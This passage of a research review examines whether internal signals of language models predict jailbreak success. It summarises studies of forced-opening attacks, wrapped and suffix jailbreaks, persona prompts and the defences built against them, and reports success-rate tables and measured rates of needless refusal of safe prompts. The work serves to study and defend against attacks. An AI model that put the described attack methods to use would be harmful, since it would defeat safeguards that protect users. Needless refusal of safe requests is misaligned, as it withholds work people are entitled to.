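In *J-Anchor* (November 2026), Yang, Zhao and Li applied the lens to real jailbreaks that force the opening of the model's answer. They used separate word lists for harm and refusal, which avoids the ambiguity in JADR's safety list. The lens gives a direction in activation space for each word, and they combined these directions into a harm direction and a refusal subspace at each layer. They then measured an activation's projections onto these, relative to the average for harmless prompts and answers.

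Both signals weakened as the model processed more of the forced opening. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level found in harmless conversations, while the harm signal remained above that level. This supports the explanation that, at least for this type of attack, the model still recognizes the harm but the recognition no longer leads it to refuse.

Yang, Zhao and Li then built a defence that restores the refusal signal. It measures both signals just before the forced opening, uses them to set a target, and raises the refusal signal whenever it falls below that target. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, with a short forced opening, for the same kind of correction using different directions.

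| Directions used | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 67.7% |
| Random | 49.5% | 0.3% | 45.4% | 34.5% |
| Logit lens | 25.2% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Difference in means | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Jacobian lens | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

In three of the four models, the lens directions worked far better than random ones, so they affect refusal. In Gemma, random directions worked almost as well. The judge counts only harmful answers as successful attacks, so a correction that garbled the output would also appear to work. The lens directions were hardly better than an ordinary difference in means, although their advantage grew when the forced opening was 500 tokens long. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 11.5% of these attacks succeeded against the lens directions and 17.9% against the difference in means.

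Yang, Zhao and Li also report that refusal signals were stronger in failed attacks while the model was writing its answer. The model may already have begun to refuse by then, so these signals could result from the attack's failure rather than predict it.

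## Do internal scores predict which jailbreak prompts succeed?

A filter that blocks prompts before the model answers needs a score calculated from the prompt alone. Researchers usually validate such scores by checking that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, which doesn't show whether higher-scoring attacks are more likely to work. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues compared attacks' scores with the models' answers and found that higher-scoring attacks succeeded less often.

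### The matched test

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public set of test requests. They used each goal twice, once as a plain request and once inside one of five wrappers, for a total of 400 prompts. The wrappers included role-play, a claim of authority and a research pretext. Harmful and harmless goals received each wrapper equally often, so a score based only on the wrapper couldn't separate them.

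The score uses attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier position when it processes a later one. Other attention-based detectors measure at positions that depend on the prompt, so adding a wrapper changes both the content and the positions measured. To keep the positions fixed, Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors into the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. They recorded how much attention the last position of the prompt gave to these vectors in 20 attention heads. A classifier built from decision trees turned the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts from another dataset, and it had an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out prompts from that dataset.

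The inserted vectors might change how a model behaves, so the researchers generated all the answers without them. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether each answer was harmful.

### The reversed ranking

Wrapping the harmful requests raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts from 0.936 to 0.803. The reported averages imply that the scores of harmful prompts fell by about 0.22, even though these prompts succeeded more often, and that the scores of harmless prompts rose by about 0.03.

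The score tended to be lower for the 27 successful attacks than for the 73 failed ones (AUROC 0.220, 95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). When Luo and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt instead of one, the AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they combined the answers.

The reversal also appeared without a wrapper. Among the plain harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.128, although only five succeeded. The score of the wrapped prompt was also more informative than how far wrapping had lowered the score. Llama refused 95 of the harmful goals without a wrapper, and wrapping made 23 of these succeed. The wrapped score ranked these successes against the remaining failures with an AUROC of 0.254, while the change in score gave 0.421, which is closer to the chance level of 0.5.

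Some of the reversal comes from differences between the wrappers. Two of the five produced 21 of the 27 successes, so a score that was lower for those two would rank many successes below failures. Subtracting each wrapper's average score raised the AUROC to 0.333, which is still clearly below chance. Successful attacks had a lower average score than failed ones for all five wrappers, but three wrappers had only two successes each.

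Longer prompts could also lower scores by diluting attention. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so extra text leaves less for the fixed vectors. Wrapping reduced total attention to the system prompt from 0.383 to 0.225. A classifier retrained on attention relative to this total had an outcome AUROC of 0.351, so dilution may explain part of the effect but not all of it.

### Why successful attacks can have lower scores

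The model's refusals may depend on the same signal as the score, which is also the likely explanation for GradSafe's reversal. Suppose five harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.35, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC for harmful intent is 0.96. If the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 0.5, the harmful prompts scoring 0.4 and 0.3 succeed and the other three fail. Every success then scores below every failure, so the AUROC for jailbreak success is 0.

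This also explains why inverting the score would not fix the filter. Harmless prompts score lowest of all, so a filter that blocked low scores would block ordinary users first. A low score would be a useful warning only among prompts already known to be harmful.

Results for individual attention heads fit this explanation. Across 1,024 heads, those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts tended to be the worst at ranking successful jailbreaks above failed ones, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Luo and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended only on the overall score and obtained an average correlation of −0.71, so most of the pattern can be explained without heads having specialised roles. They propose a slightly different explanation, that wrapping may weaken the features the score uses and separately change whatever controls compliance. The experiment doesn't distinguish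 this from the possibility that the score and compliance depend on the same signal.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found a similar relationship in its forced-opening experiment, which used no wrapper. With the weak opening, the model refused only some harmful prompts, and it was more likely to refuse those with higher harm readings. The harm probe's AUROC for predicting success was 0.37 at one layer and 0.28 at another. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing. With a full-strength opening, the model answered 97 of 100 harmful prompts, which left few refusals for any score to predict. The average harm reading was about the same for answered and refused prompts.

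Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found an association in the same direction in a much larger study of optimised suffixes, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations for each of four models. They measured how far each suffix lowered the activation's projection on the refusal direction. When the fall was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were between 3.6 times (Llama 3.2 1B) and 35 times (Llama 2 7B) as high.

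The projection of the plain request, without a suffix, predicted success by itself only in Vicuna. When the researchers included both the starting projection and the fall, a low starting value was also associated with success in Qwen and Llama 2. The final projection is the starting value minus the fall, so successful suffixes mostly left the model with a weak refusal signal. The size of the fall predicted success well in this study, unlike in the matched test, but the two studies measured different signals and tested different kinds of attack.

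Scores may also fall because they respond to wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but they detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the grammar. In three models, the classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. Paraphrasing the prompts removed most of the errors.

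The probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* wrongly flagged 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, compared with 40% to 80% for Wang, Wei and colleagues' classifiers. But it too scored harmful prompts much lower when their phrasing differed from its training examples, with an average of 0.49 instead of 0.97.

Reliance on wording can explain why wrapping made harmful prompts harder to recognize. It can explain the reversal only if the wording also affects refusal, as grammatical form does in the models Klerings and colleagues tested. If the wording had no effect on refusal, a score based on it would rank successes and failures at random.

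### What the reversal does to a filter

Luo and colleagues turned their score into a filter. They set the cut-off using only safe prompts, so that the filter would block about 5% or 10% of them. The table shows the filter's effect on the 100 wrapped harmful prompts. The last column gives the number of successful attacks that random blocking would stop on average at the same false-alarm rate.

| Intended false alarms | Measured false alarms | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Successes stopped at random |
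|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 31 of 73 | 4 of 27 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 59 of 73 | 8 of 27 | 3.0 |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 35% of attacks and 5.7% of harmless prompts. It stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as a random filter with the same false alarm rate would have, because it is still good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. But it mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. Only four of the 35 attacks it blocked were successful ones, compared with about nine if 35 of the 100 attacks had been picked at random. A random filter that blocked 35% of attacks, however, would also block 35% of harmless prompts.

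Of the 65 attacks that passed the filter, 23 (35%) succeeded, compared with 27% without the filter. The filter still reduced the total number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. If harmless prompts are also counted and are as common as attacks, the share of passing prompts that lead to harmful answers rises only from 13.5% to about 14.2%.

Luo and colleagues estimate that the reversed ranking explains 24%, or about five, of the 23 successful jailbreaks that the filter missed at the 5% setting. They attribute 53% to prompts that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, and 23% to the general fall in scores after wrapping. At the 10% setting, the share explained by the reversed ranking rises to 53%.

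A cut-off may also fail on new types of prompt. On WildJailbreak, a dataset of more varied attacks, a cut-off set to give 1% false alarms on the original safe prompts caught 3% of harmful prompts. A cut-off chosen using the new data would have caught 25%. The harmless prompts in WildJailbreak had a different range of scores, and the old cut-off was too high for them.

### Other measurements and models

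The reversal doesn't depend on the three inserted vectors. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other scores, and all four had outcome AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 on the wrapped prompts. The first used random rare tokens in place of the learned vectors, and the second measured attention without inserting anything. The other two were adapted from published detectors. One measures attention to the system prompt, and the other compares the model's preference for refusal words with its preference for agreeable words at each layer. They differ from the published detectors in several ways, so these results don't show how the originals would perform.

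Llama Guard, used here to classify the prompts, had an AUROC of 0.507 for predicting which attacks succeeded, which is close to chance. Its reported figures imply that it flagged 99 of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, including all 27 that succeeded, and about 31 of the 100 wrapped harmless ones. Because it gave nearly all the attacks the same label, it could barely distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Blocking every flagged prompt would still have stopped all the successful attacks, but it would also have blocked many harmless prompts.

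To test other models, the researchers recalculated the score from each of three models and compared it with the outcomes on each model. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval is entirely below 0.5.

| Model used for the score | Outcomes on Llama | Outcomes on Mistral | Outcomes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220* | 0.491 | 0.163* |
| Mistral | 0.292* | 0.470 | 0.190* |
| Qwen | 0.172* | 0.386 | 0.078* |

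The results depended more on the model answering the prompts than on the model used to compute the score. For Llama and Qwen, every score predicted jailbreak success in the opposite direction from expected, while for Mistral no score was clearly better or worse than chance. Mistral answers most harmful requests even without a jailbreak wrapper, so its refusals probably depend less on any harm signal. The Qwen results are based on only ten successful jailbreaks.

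### Stronger attacks and different judges

Luo and colleagues also tested seven stronger attacks on Llama. The table shows the success rates that Llama Guard 3 judged before and after each attack, then the outcome AUROC under that judge and under a Qwen3 model with a written rubric. The asterisk means the same as before.

| Type of attack | Success: plain, then attacked | AUROC: Llama Guard 3 | AUROC: Qwen3 |
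|---|---|---|---|
| Many random variations of the prompt | 10%, 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Long prompt filled with examples | 10%, 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Optimised suffix | 11%, 17% | 0.19* | 0.26* |
| Fluent wrapper refined by search | 5%, 34% | 0.20* | 0.24* |
| Rewriting by a second model | 5%, 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Rewriting with a tree search | 2%, 16% | 0.31 | 0.21* |
| Rewriting with learned strategies | 2%, 38% | 0.28* | 0.51 |

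The reversal is clear under both judges for optimised suffixes and fluent wrappers. For the other attacks, it depends on the judge or is absent. No result in either table is clearly above chance, so the score never reliably predicted success.

The 23 results in the two tables all reuse the same pool of 200 goals, so Luo and colleagues estimate that together they carry about as much information as 2.5 independent results. The pooled AUROC is 0.313, with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422. On WildJailbreak, which has different prompts, the score had an AUROC of 0.359 across 350 attacks, 133 of which succeeded.

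The judges are another weak point. On Llama, the original result hardly changed when Qwen3 replaced Llama Guard 3 as the judge, although Qwen3 counted about half as many successes. Among attacks that used a second model for rewriting, Llama Guard 3 counted 52% as successful and Qwen3 only 7%. Llama Guard 3 had guided some of the searches for successful prompts, so those searches may have favoured answers that it labels harmful, whether or not they are useful. Mu points out that an answer can be labelled harmful for its toxic language without providing what the user asked for.

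Luo and colleagues dropped a third judge after it counted about 30% of plain refusals as successes. No human who was blind to the scores checked a sample of the labels. The exact AUROCs are therefore uncertain, but only an unusual pattern of labelling errors would produce the same reversal under two judges on Llama.

### Training a score on outcomes

The information needed to predict success may still be present before the model answers, even if a harm score uses it in the wrong direction. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same kind of attention measurements but labelled each harmful prompt by whether the attack had succeeded. They tested it only on goals it had not seen in training.

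On the wrapped prompts, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.930. Knowing only how often each wrapper succeeded would have given about 0.77, so the classifier had learned more than which wrappers work. When the researchers withheld one type of wrapper from training and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.875. With a cut-off that blocked 35 of the 100 wrapped attacks, the same number the harm filter blocked, the classifier would have let through about 4 successful attacks, compared with the harm filter's 23. This comparison uses only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block harmless prompts.

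On WildJailbreak the AUROC was lower, at 0.725, but still above the 0.651 of the best classifier that used only the words in the prompt. The training and test prompts were different but all came from WildJailbreak, so 0.725 doesn't measure transfer from the five wrappers to natural attacks. The result for wrapped prompts depends partly on the judge. With Qwen3's labels, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and the 14 successes were too few to show that the classifier predicted success better than each wrapper's success rate alone.

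Earlier work found that probes of this kind can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes on the activation at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. With equal numbers of successes and failures, and every attack method represented in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B.

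Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful attacks in turn from the probes' training data. Accuracy on the withheld attack often fell below that of random guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. Few probes exceeded 80%. Ministral was an exception, with consistently better transfer. Nonlinear probes had much the same trouble. The researchers conclude that different attacks depend on different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that a more complex common feature might exist.

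A probe can do worse than chance on a new attack if a feature that correlated with success in its training attacks correlates with failure in the new one. Suppose the training attacks succeed when they make a request resemble fiction, so the probe learns to predict success from fictional language. If a new attack works by disguising requests as code, its more fictional prompts may fail more often.

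The two studies' results are less contradictory than they look. Luo and colleagues withheld one of five fixed wrappers, each of which puts a pretext around an unchanged request. Kirch and colleagues withheld attacks from a much more varied collection, which included prompts with altered spelling and long lists of examples. Transfer should be easier between similar wrappers than between such varied attacks.

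The studies also used different measures, and accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a cut-off. Suppose a probe predicts success for scores above 0.5, and an unfamiliar attack lowers all its scores. If three successful prompts score 0.4 and one failed prompt scores 0.2, the probe predicts four failures and is 25% accurate, yet its AUROC is 1 because every successful prompt scores higher than the failed one. A shift like this could explain some of the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found, particularly if the withheld attack had unequal numbers of successes and failures. A new cut-off would help in that case, but the probe would need new training data if the ranking had reversed.

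### Attribution graphs and four successful attacks

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, July 2026) uses attribution graphs to compare Llama-2-7B-Chat's whole computation instead of one score. An attribution graph maps the features active on a prompt, with links that estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. A link's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the second feature's input with respect to that activation.

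The researchers built graphs for 30 attack prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt, using the first six layers of the model. Four of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then calculated how strongly four differences between the paired graphs correlated with success. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

| Difference between the graphs | Correlation with success | p-value |
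|---|---|---|
| Share of features without a match | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Number of features the attack suppressed | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Number of new features | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 |

Path rerouting measures how much an attack changes the strength of paths, which are chains of links. A path's strength is the product of its links' strengths, so a path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the second link falls to 0.1 under attack, the path's strength falls to 0.05, a relative change of 75%. The measure averages these relative changes over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks send the computation along different routes rather than simply switching safety features off.

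Four successes are too few to support such a general conclusion. One of the four answers begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language" and, according to the paper, then gives technical content. If a stricter judge counted this answer as a failure, the correlation would fall to about 0.32 and the p-value would rise to about 0.09.

All the direct attacks, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, failed. The four attacks that succeeded moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Among the 11 gradual attacks, every success had more rerouting than every failure, but the researchers grouped the prompts and chose the dividing line after seeing the results. The comparison prompts were harmless requests, not the same harmful requests without the attack, so rerouting may partly measure how far the attack moved from the harmless topic.

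The study's own checks weaken the result further. When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs from six layers to 16, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the rerouting values from the two versions were almost unrelated. Wagle and colleagues attribute this to the added layers, where the learned features reproduce the model's computation poorly, but the paper's quality measurements show the same problem in two of the original six layers.

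They also collected 500 new pairs, including 42 successful attacks, in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. Rerouting was zero for every pair because the graphs had no paths in common, so this larger sample couldn't test the finding. They then removed the three strongest new features from each of the four successful attacks, but refusal didn't return in any of them. Path rerouting may still indicate one type of attack, but the evidence is too weak to use it as a predictor.

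### How much a prompt can reveal

When a model chooses its words at random, a score calculated from the prompt can't predict which answers to that prompt will be harmful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports sampling 100 answers to one wrapped prompt from each of three models. All three sometimes complied and sometimes refused. In some of the models, activations from the first ten tokens of the answer did reveal the outcome. The signal was much weaker in Mistral 7B, but that result is less reliable because one outcome was much more common than the other.

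Because language models sample their responses randomly, even a score that ranks prompts perfectly by success rate can't always predict which of two prompts will succeed on a single try. Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and the score ranks the first higher. If we try each prompt once, the chance that only the first succeeds is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that only the second succeeds is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When exactly one succeeds, it is the higher-ranked prompt 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69% of the time.

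Jailbreak success is easier to predict once the model has produced the first few words of its answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 720 attempts using three types of attack on four models. At each step of the answer, it subtracted the model's average score for refusal words from its average score for compliance words. The average difference over the first five tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.771, and a classifier using 13 measurements of this kind reached 0.826. As expected, attempts with a larger difference were more likely to succeed, whereas the harm scores in the matched test pointed in the wrong direction.

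The score may partly reflect the outcome itself, because a failed attack often produces a refusal within the first words of the response. The 720 attempts also combine models and attacks whose success rates ranged from 5% to 80%, so a score that only distinguished these groups would still predict success better than chance.

Park and colleagues used the signal to stop answers early. This cut the overall jailbreak success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping answers to any of the ordinary harmless requests they tested. Nearly all the reduction came from stopping attacks that used optimised suffixes or fictional wrappers. The success rate of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation did not change in any of the four models.

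## Do internal measures predict which models and settings are vulnerable?

A score that ranks individual prompts badly could still show which models and settings are vulnerable to jailbreaks, because averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise in single outcomes. Settings include the persona a developer assigns to a model. In the six-model comparison, SafetyAUC was only weakly related to harmful answers, but other studies cover more models and settings, and some change the internal signals through training.

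### Assigned personas

Developers often use the system prompt to give a model a role or a tone. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions affect jailbreaks even when they are unrelated to safety. For each of seven open models, they prepared three existing attacks on 50 harmful requests. They then sent the same attack prompts to the model with no persona and with each of five personas, which each had one strong personality trait. The models always chose the most likely next token, so differences between personas didn't come from random sampling. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

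Without an attack, no model gave a harmful answer under any persona. The table shows success rates for one attack, which adds a suffix and adjusts it using the model's token probabilities.

| Model | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
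| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |

No trait was consistently safe or unsafe. The conscientious persona raised the attack's success rate by 56 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but left it unchanged in Llama-2-13B. The effect also depended on the requests, since the same attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B on two other sets of harmful requests, whatever the persona. Random sampling raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B without a persona from 2% to as much as 20%, and narrowed the gaps between personas.

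### What a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 means

Park, Kim and colleagues recorded Llama-2-13B's activations just before it answered the suffix attack, for each of the 50 requests in each of the six settings (300 cases). They trained a linear probe that separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of about 0.97. They then averaged the projections on the probe's direction for each persona. These averages correlated with the personas' attack success rates at 0.96 at layer 4, 0.98 at layer 16 and 0.95 at layer 32. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.98 at a late layer.

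The paper describes this direction as related to refusal. A high projection on it is associated with jailbreak success, because the researchers trained the probe to predict success, whereas the usual convention, as in the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, is that a high projection is associated with refusal. The paper doesn't report how similar the two directions are.

Each correlation also seems to rest on only five points, one per persona. The paper reports a p-value of 0.013 for a correlation of 0.952, which is what five points would give, while six would give about 0.003. With five points, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.44 to almost 1.

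A strong correlation was likely in any case, because the same 300 outcomes determined both the probe's direction and the success rates. Suppose a probe gives every successful attack a score of 1 and every failed one a score of −1. A persona with 38% successes then averages 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24, and one with 6% averages 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88. Each persona's average is an exact linear function of its success rate, so the correlation is 1 whatever the probe relies on. The correlation across personas therefore adds little evidence beyond the AUROC.

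A second test used 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Philosophy Tutor". The suffix attack's success rate on Llama-2-13B ranged from 4% to 64% across these roles. The probe trained on the personality prompts predicted individual outcomes with an AUROC of 0.89, but the correlation between average projection and success rate fell to 0.61, so the projection accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rate between roles. This figure better indicates how well the probe would work on a new system prompt, but the test used the same model, attack and requests.

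These results support the conclusion that, for this model and attack, the activations before the answer contain information about whether the attack will work, and that changing the system prompt changes that information. Park, Kim and colleagues didn't test whether moving activations along the direction changes attack success, and they state that they haven't shown the direction to be a cause. The probe also can't compare models, because each model needs its own probe and its own set of attack results. One model's attack results can't be used for another, since they can differ widely. With the role "Data Analyst", the attack succeeded 74% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 12% on Llama-2-13B.

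The probe's results agree in one respect with the matched test by Luo and colleagues, in which their harm score ranked attacks backwards and a score trained on outcomes ranked them well.

### Predicting vulnerability from a model's answers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict vulnerability without any internal access. Their method compares a new model's answers with those of models that someone has already tested:

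1. Send the same few prompts, called probes, to every model.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the content of the whole text.
3. For each pair of models, calculate the distance between their embeddings on each probe, and take the square root of the average squared distance.
4. Place the models in an eight-dimensional space that roughly preserves these distances.
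5. Predict the new model's attack success rate from its position and the known rates of the other models.

For example, if two models' answers are 0.6 apart on one probe and 0.8 apart on another, the distance between the models is √((0.36 + 0.64) / 2), or about 0.71.

Helm and colleagues collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and used the 79 with complete data for prediction. The full test had 2,622 prompts, nearly all of them attacks. In each of 200 random splits, they treated 50 models as already tested and predicted the success rates of the other 29. They also tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models, and measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.25.

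With five attack prompts as probes, the method scored 0.67, while counting how many of them succeeded scored 0.59. A weighted combination of the two scored 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50. But the benefit of comparing models shrank quickly as the number of probes grew. The combination's average error in the predicted success rate was lower than that of counting alone by 5.2 percentage points with five probes, 2.4 with 10, and 0.3 with 50, so counting is almost as accurate for anyone who can send a model 50 probes.

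Probes from a harmless category predicted success rates about as well as those from a typical harmful category. The method therefore seems to detect a general similarity between models, which may come from shared training data or methods. It usually predicted a model's success rate better than the average for other models from the same provider did, so the similarity it detects is more than a shared provider. However, because the splits were random, the models already tested could include close relatives of the one being predicted. Leaving out whole providers would show how well the method works on an unfamiliar model family.

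These figures use keyword matching to count successes. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers to 493 of the prompts, and the success rates from the two methods correlated at 0.86 across models. This correlation supports the ranking of models more than the exact rates.

The method also worked across different settings of a single model. Helm and colleagues tested 100 system prompts on Gemma 3 4B, and the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the prompt. With 50 probes, the combination identified the most vulnerable quarter of these settings with a score of 0.86.

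We don't yet know whether internal access would improve such predictions. Helm and colleagues used only answers. Park, Kim and colleagues didn't compare their probe with a small sample of attacks on each persona, and Prosvirnin and colleagues didn't compare SafetyAUC with such a sample either. An internal measure would be useful if it reduced the error that remains after a few dozen test attacks, or if it achieved the same accuracy with fewer resources.

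Helm and colleagues also used the distances to choose defences. Each defence was an example of a refused attack, placed before the user's prompt. The defence that worked best on the nearest tested model reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for a defence from the same provider. But when models were given the examples that protected them best, the share of harmless prompts they answered fell from 73% to 41%.

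### Why refusing isn't the same as being robust

A model can refuse every request in a test and still be likely to answer some of them on another try. Suppose its response to a harmful request begins with "I" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time. Every response beginning with "I" is a refusal, and 80% of those beginning with "Sure" are harmful. A test that always takes the most likely token records a refusal, although a sampled response has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 chance of being harmful.

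In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) call this chance harmful reachability. In principle, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that a judge would label harmful. There are too many possible answers to check, so they follow at most two likely tokens at each step for eight tokens, which gives at most 2⁸ = 256 openings. A Qwen model labels each opening, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. This total leaves out harmful answers on unlikely branches.

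Four models were tested on 100 harmful requests, first without a jailbreak and then with 18 jailbreak templates. The table gives the reachability for the plain requests and for the most effective template. The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer under any template when the models sampled their answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, most likely tokens | Reachability: plain | Reachability: best template | Requests answered at least once |
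|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

All four models look perfectly safe in the first column, but their reachability on plain requests differs about a hundredfold.

Low reachability on plain requests doesn't guarantee robustness. The two Qwen models had almost no reachability on these requests, but with the most effective template they were more likely than Mistral to give a harmful answer. Judged by plain requests alone, Mistral would have seemed the least robust, and the Qwen models would have seemed close to Llama.

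The last column also hides differences because it reflects many attempts per request. The 76.7% equals 23 out of 30, which suggests that it comes from a subset of 30 requests used for sampling. Each of these requests had 100 sampled answers per template, or 1,800 in total. Even if each answer had only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 1,800 would be harmful about 83% of the time.

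The zero for Mistral is surprising. Luo and colleagues gave a Mistral model harmful requests from the same benchmark, without any wrapper, and counted harmful answers to 68% of them. Different judges, model versions or sampling settings might explain the gap, but the first column may not describe how Mistral normally behaves.

Eight tokens are also too few to contain detailed instructions, so the judge's verdict mostly reflects whether the model has started to comply. It doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer would be useful.

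To check reachability, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 complete answers for each of 540 request-template pairs and had a different judge label them. Within each of the four models, reachability had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.73 with the sampled success rate. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request gave 2.6 to 7.4 times the success rate of choosing one at random. Reachability therefore predicts outcomes in the right direction, unlike most harm scores, but it has the advantage of using the probabilities of the answers themselves.

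Reachability was less reliable for picking out a single successful prompt. In automated searches for jailbreaks on four models, prompts that Kapoor and colleagues selected by reachability succeeded 18% to 37% of the time, compared with 38% to 73% for prompts selected from the same searches by a judge that read complete answers.

### Training harm recognition and refusal together

Comparisons between models or personas can't show that an internal signal causes vulnerability, because they also differ in many other ways. Training experiments can test this by changing the signal. In one of Mosafer's preference-trained models, refusal rose while SafetyAUC, an internal measure, fell.

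*HARC* describes a training method that strengthens the harm and refusal signals on harmful requests. It measures each signal by the cosine similarity between the activation and the matching direction, at the same two prompt positions as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. On a harmful request, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − harm similarity) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal similarity)

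The penalty is the total amount by which the two similarities fall below 0.5, so similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. On a harmless request, the method penalizes any positive similarity. It applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model can react to harm it detects only after it starts answering. Training also includes ordinary examples of refusal and a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

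The researchers compared this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. They had GPT-4o rate each answer to an attack from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average rating to between 0 and 1. They call this score an attack success rate, but a score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer received a 2, the rating for vague answers and warnings.

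| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Refusal training | *HARC* | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Refusal training | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Coding disguise | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
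| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| Average of five capability tests | 0.668 | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

*HARC* reduced harmful answers about as much as refusal training on some attacks and more on others, without the rise in needless refusals. The penalty for changing harmless answers explains part of this advantage. With only that penalty added to refusal training, Llama's needless refusals fell to 6.5%, but its average harm score on three of the attacks was 0.233. Adding the two internal signals lowered that score to 0.120 in Llama, and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen. This is the study's best evidence that changing the signals made the models harder to jailbreak.

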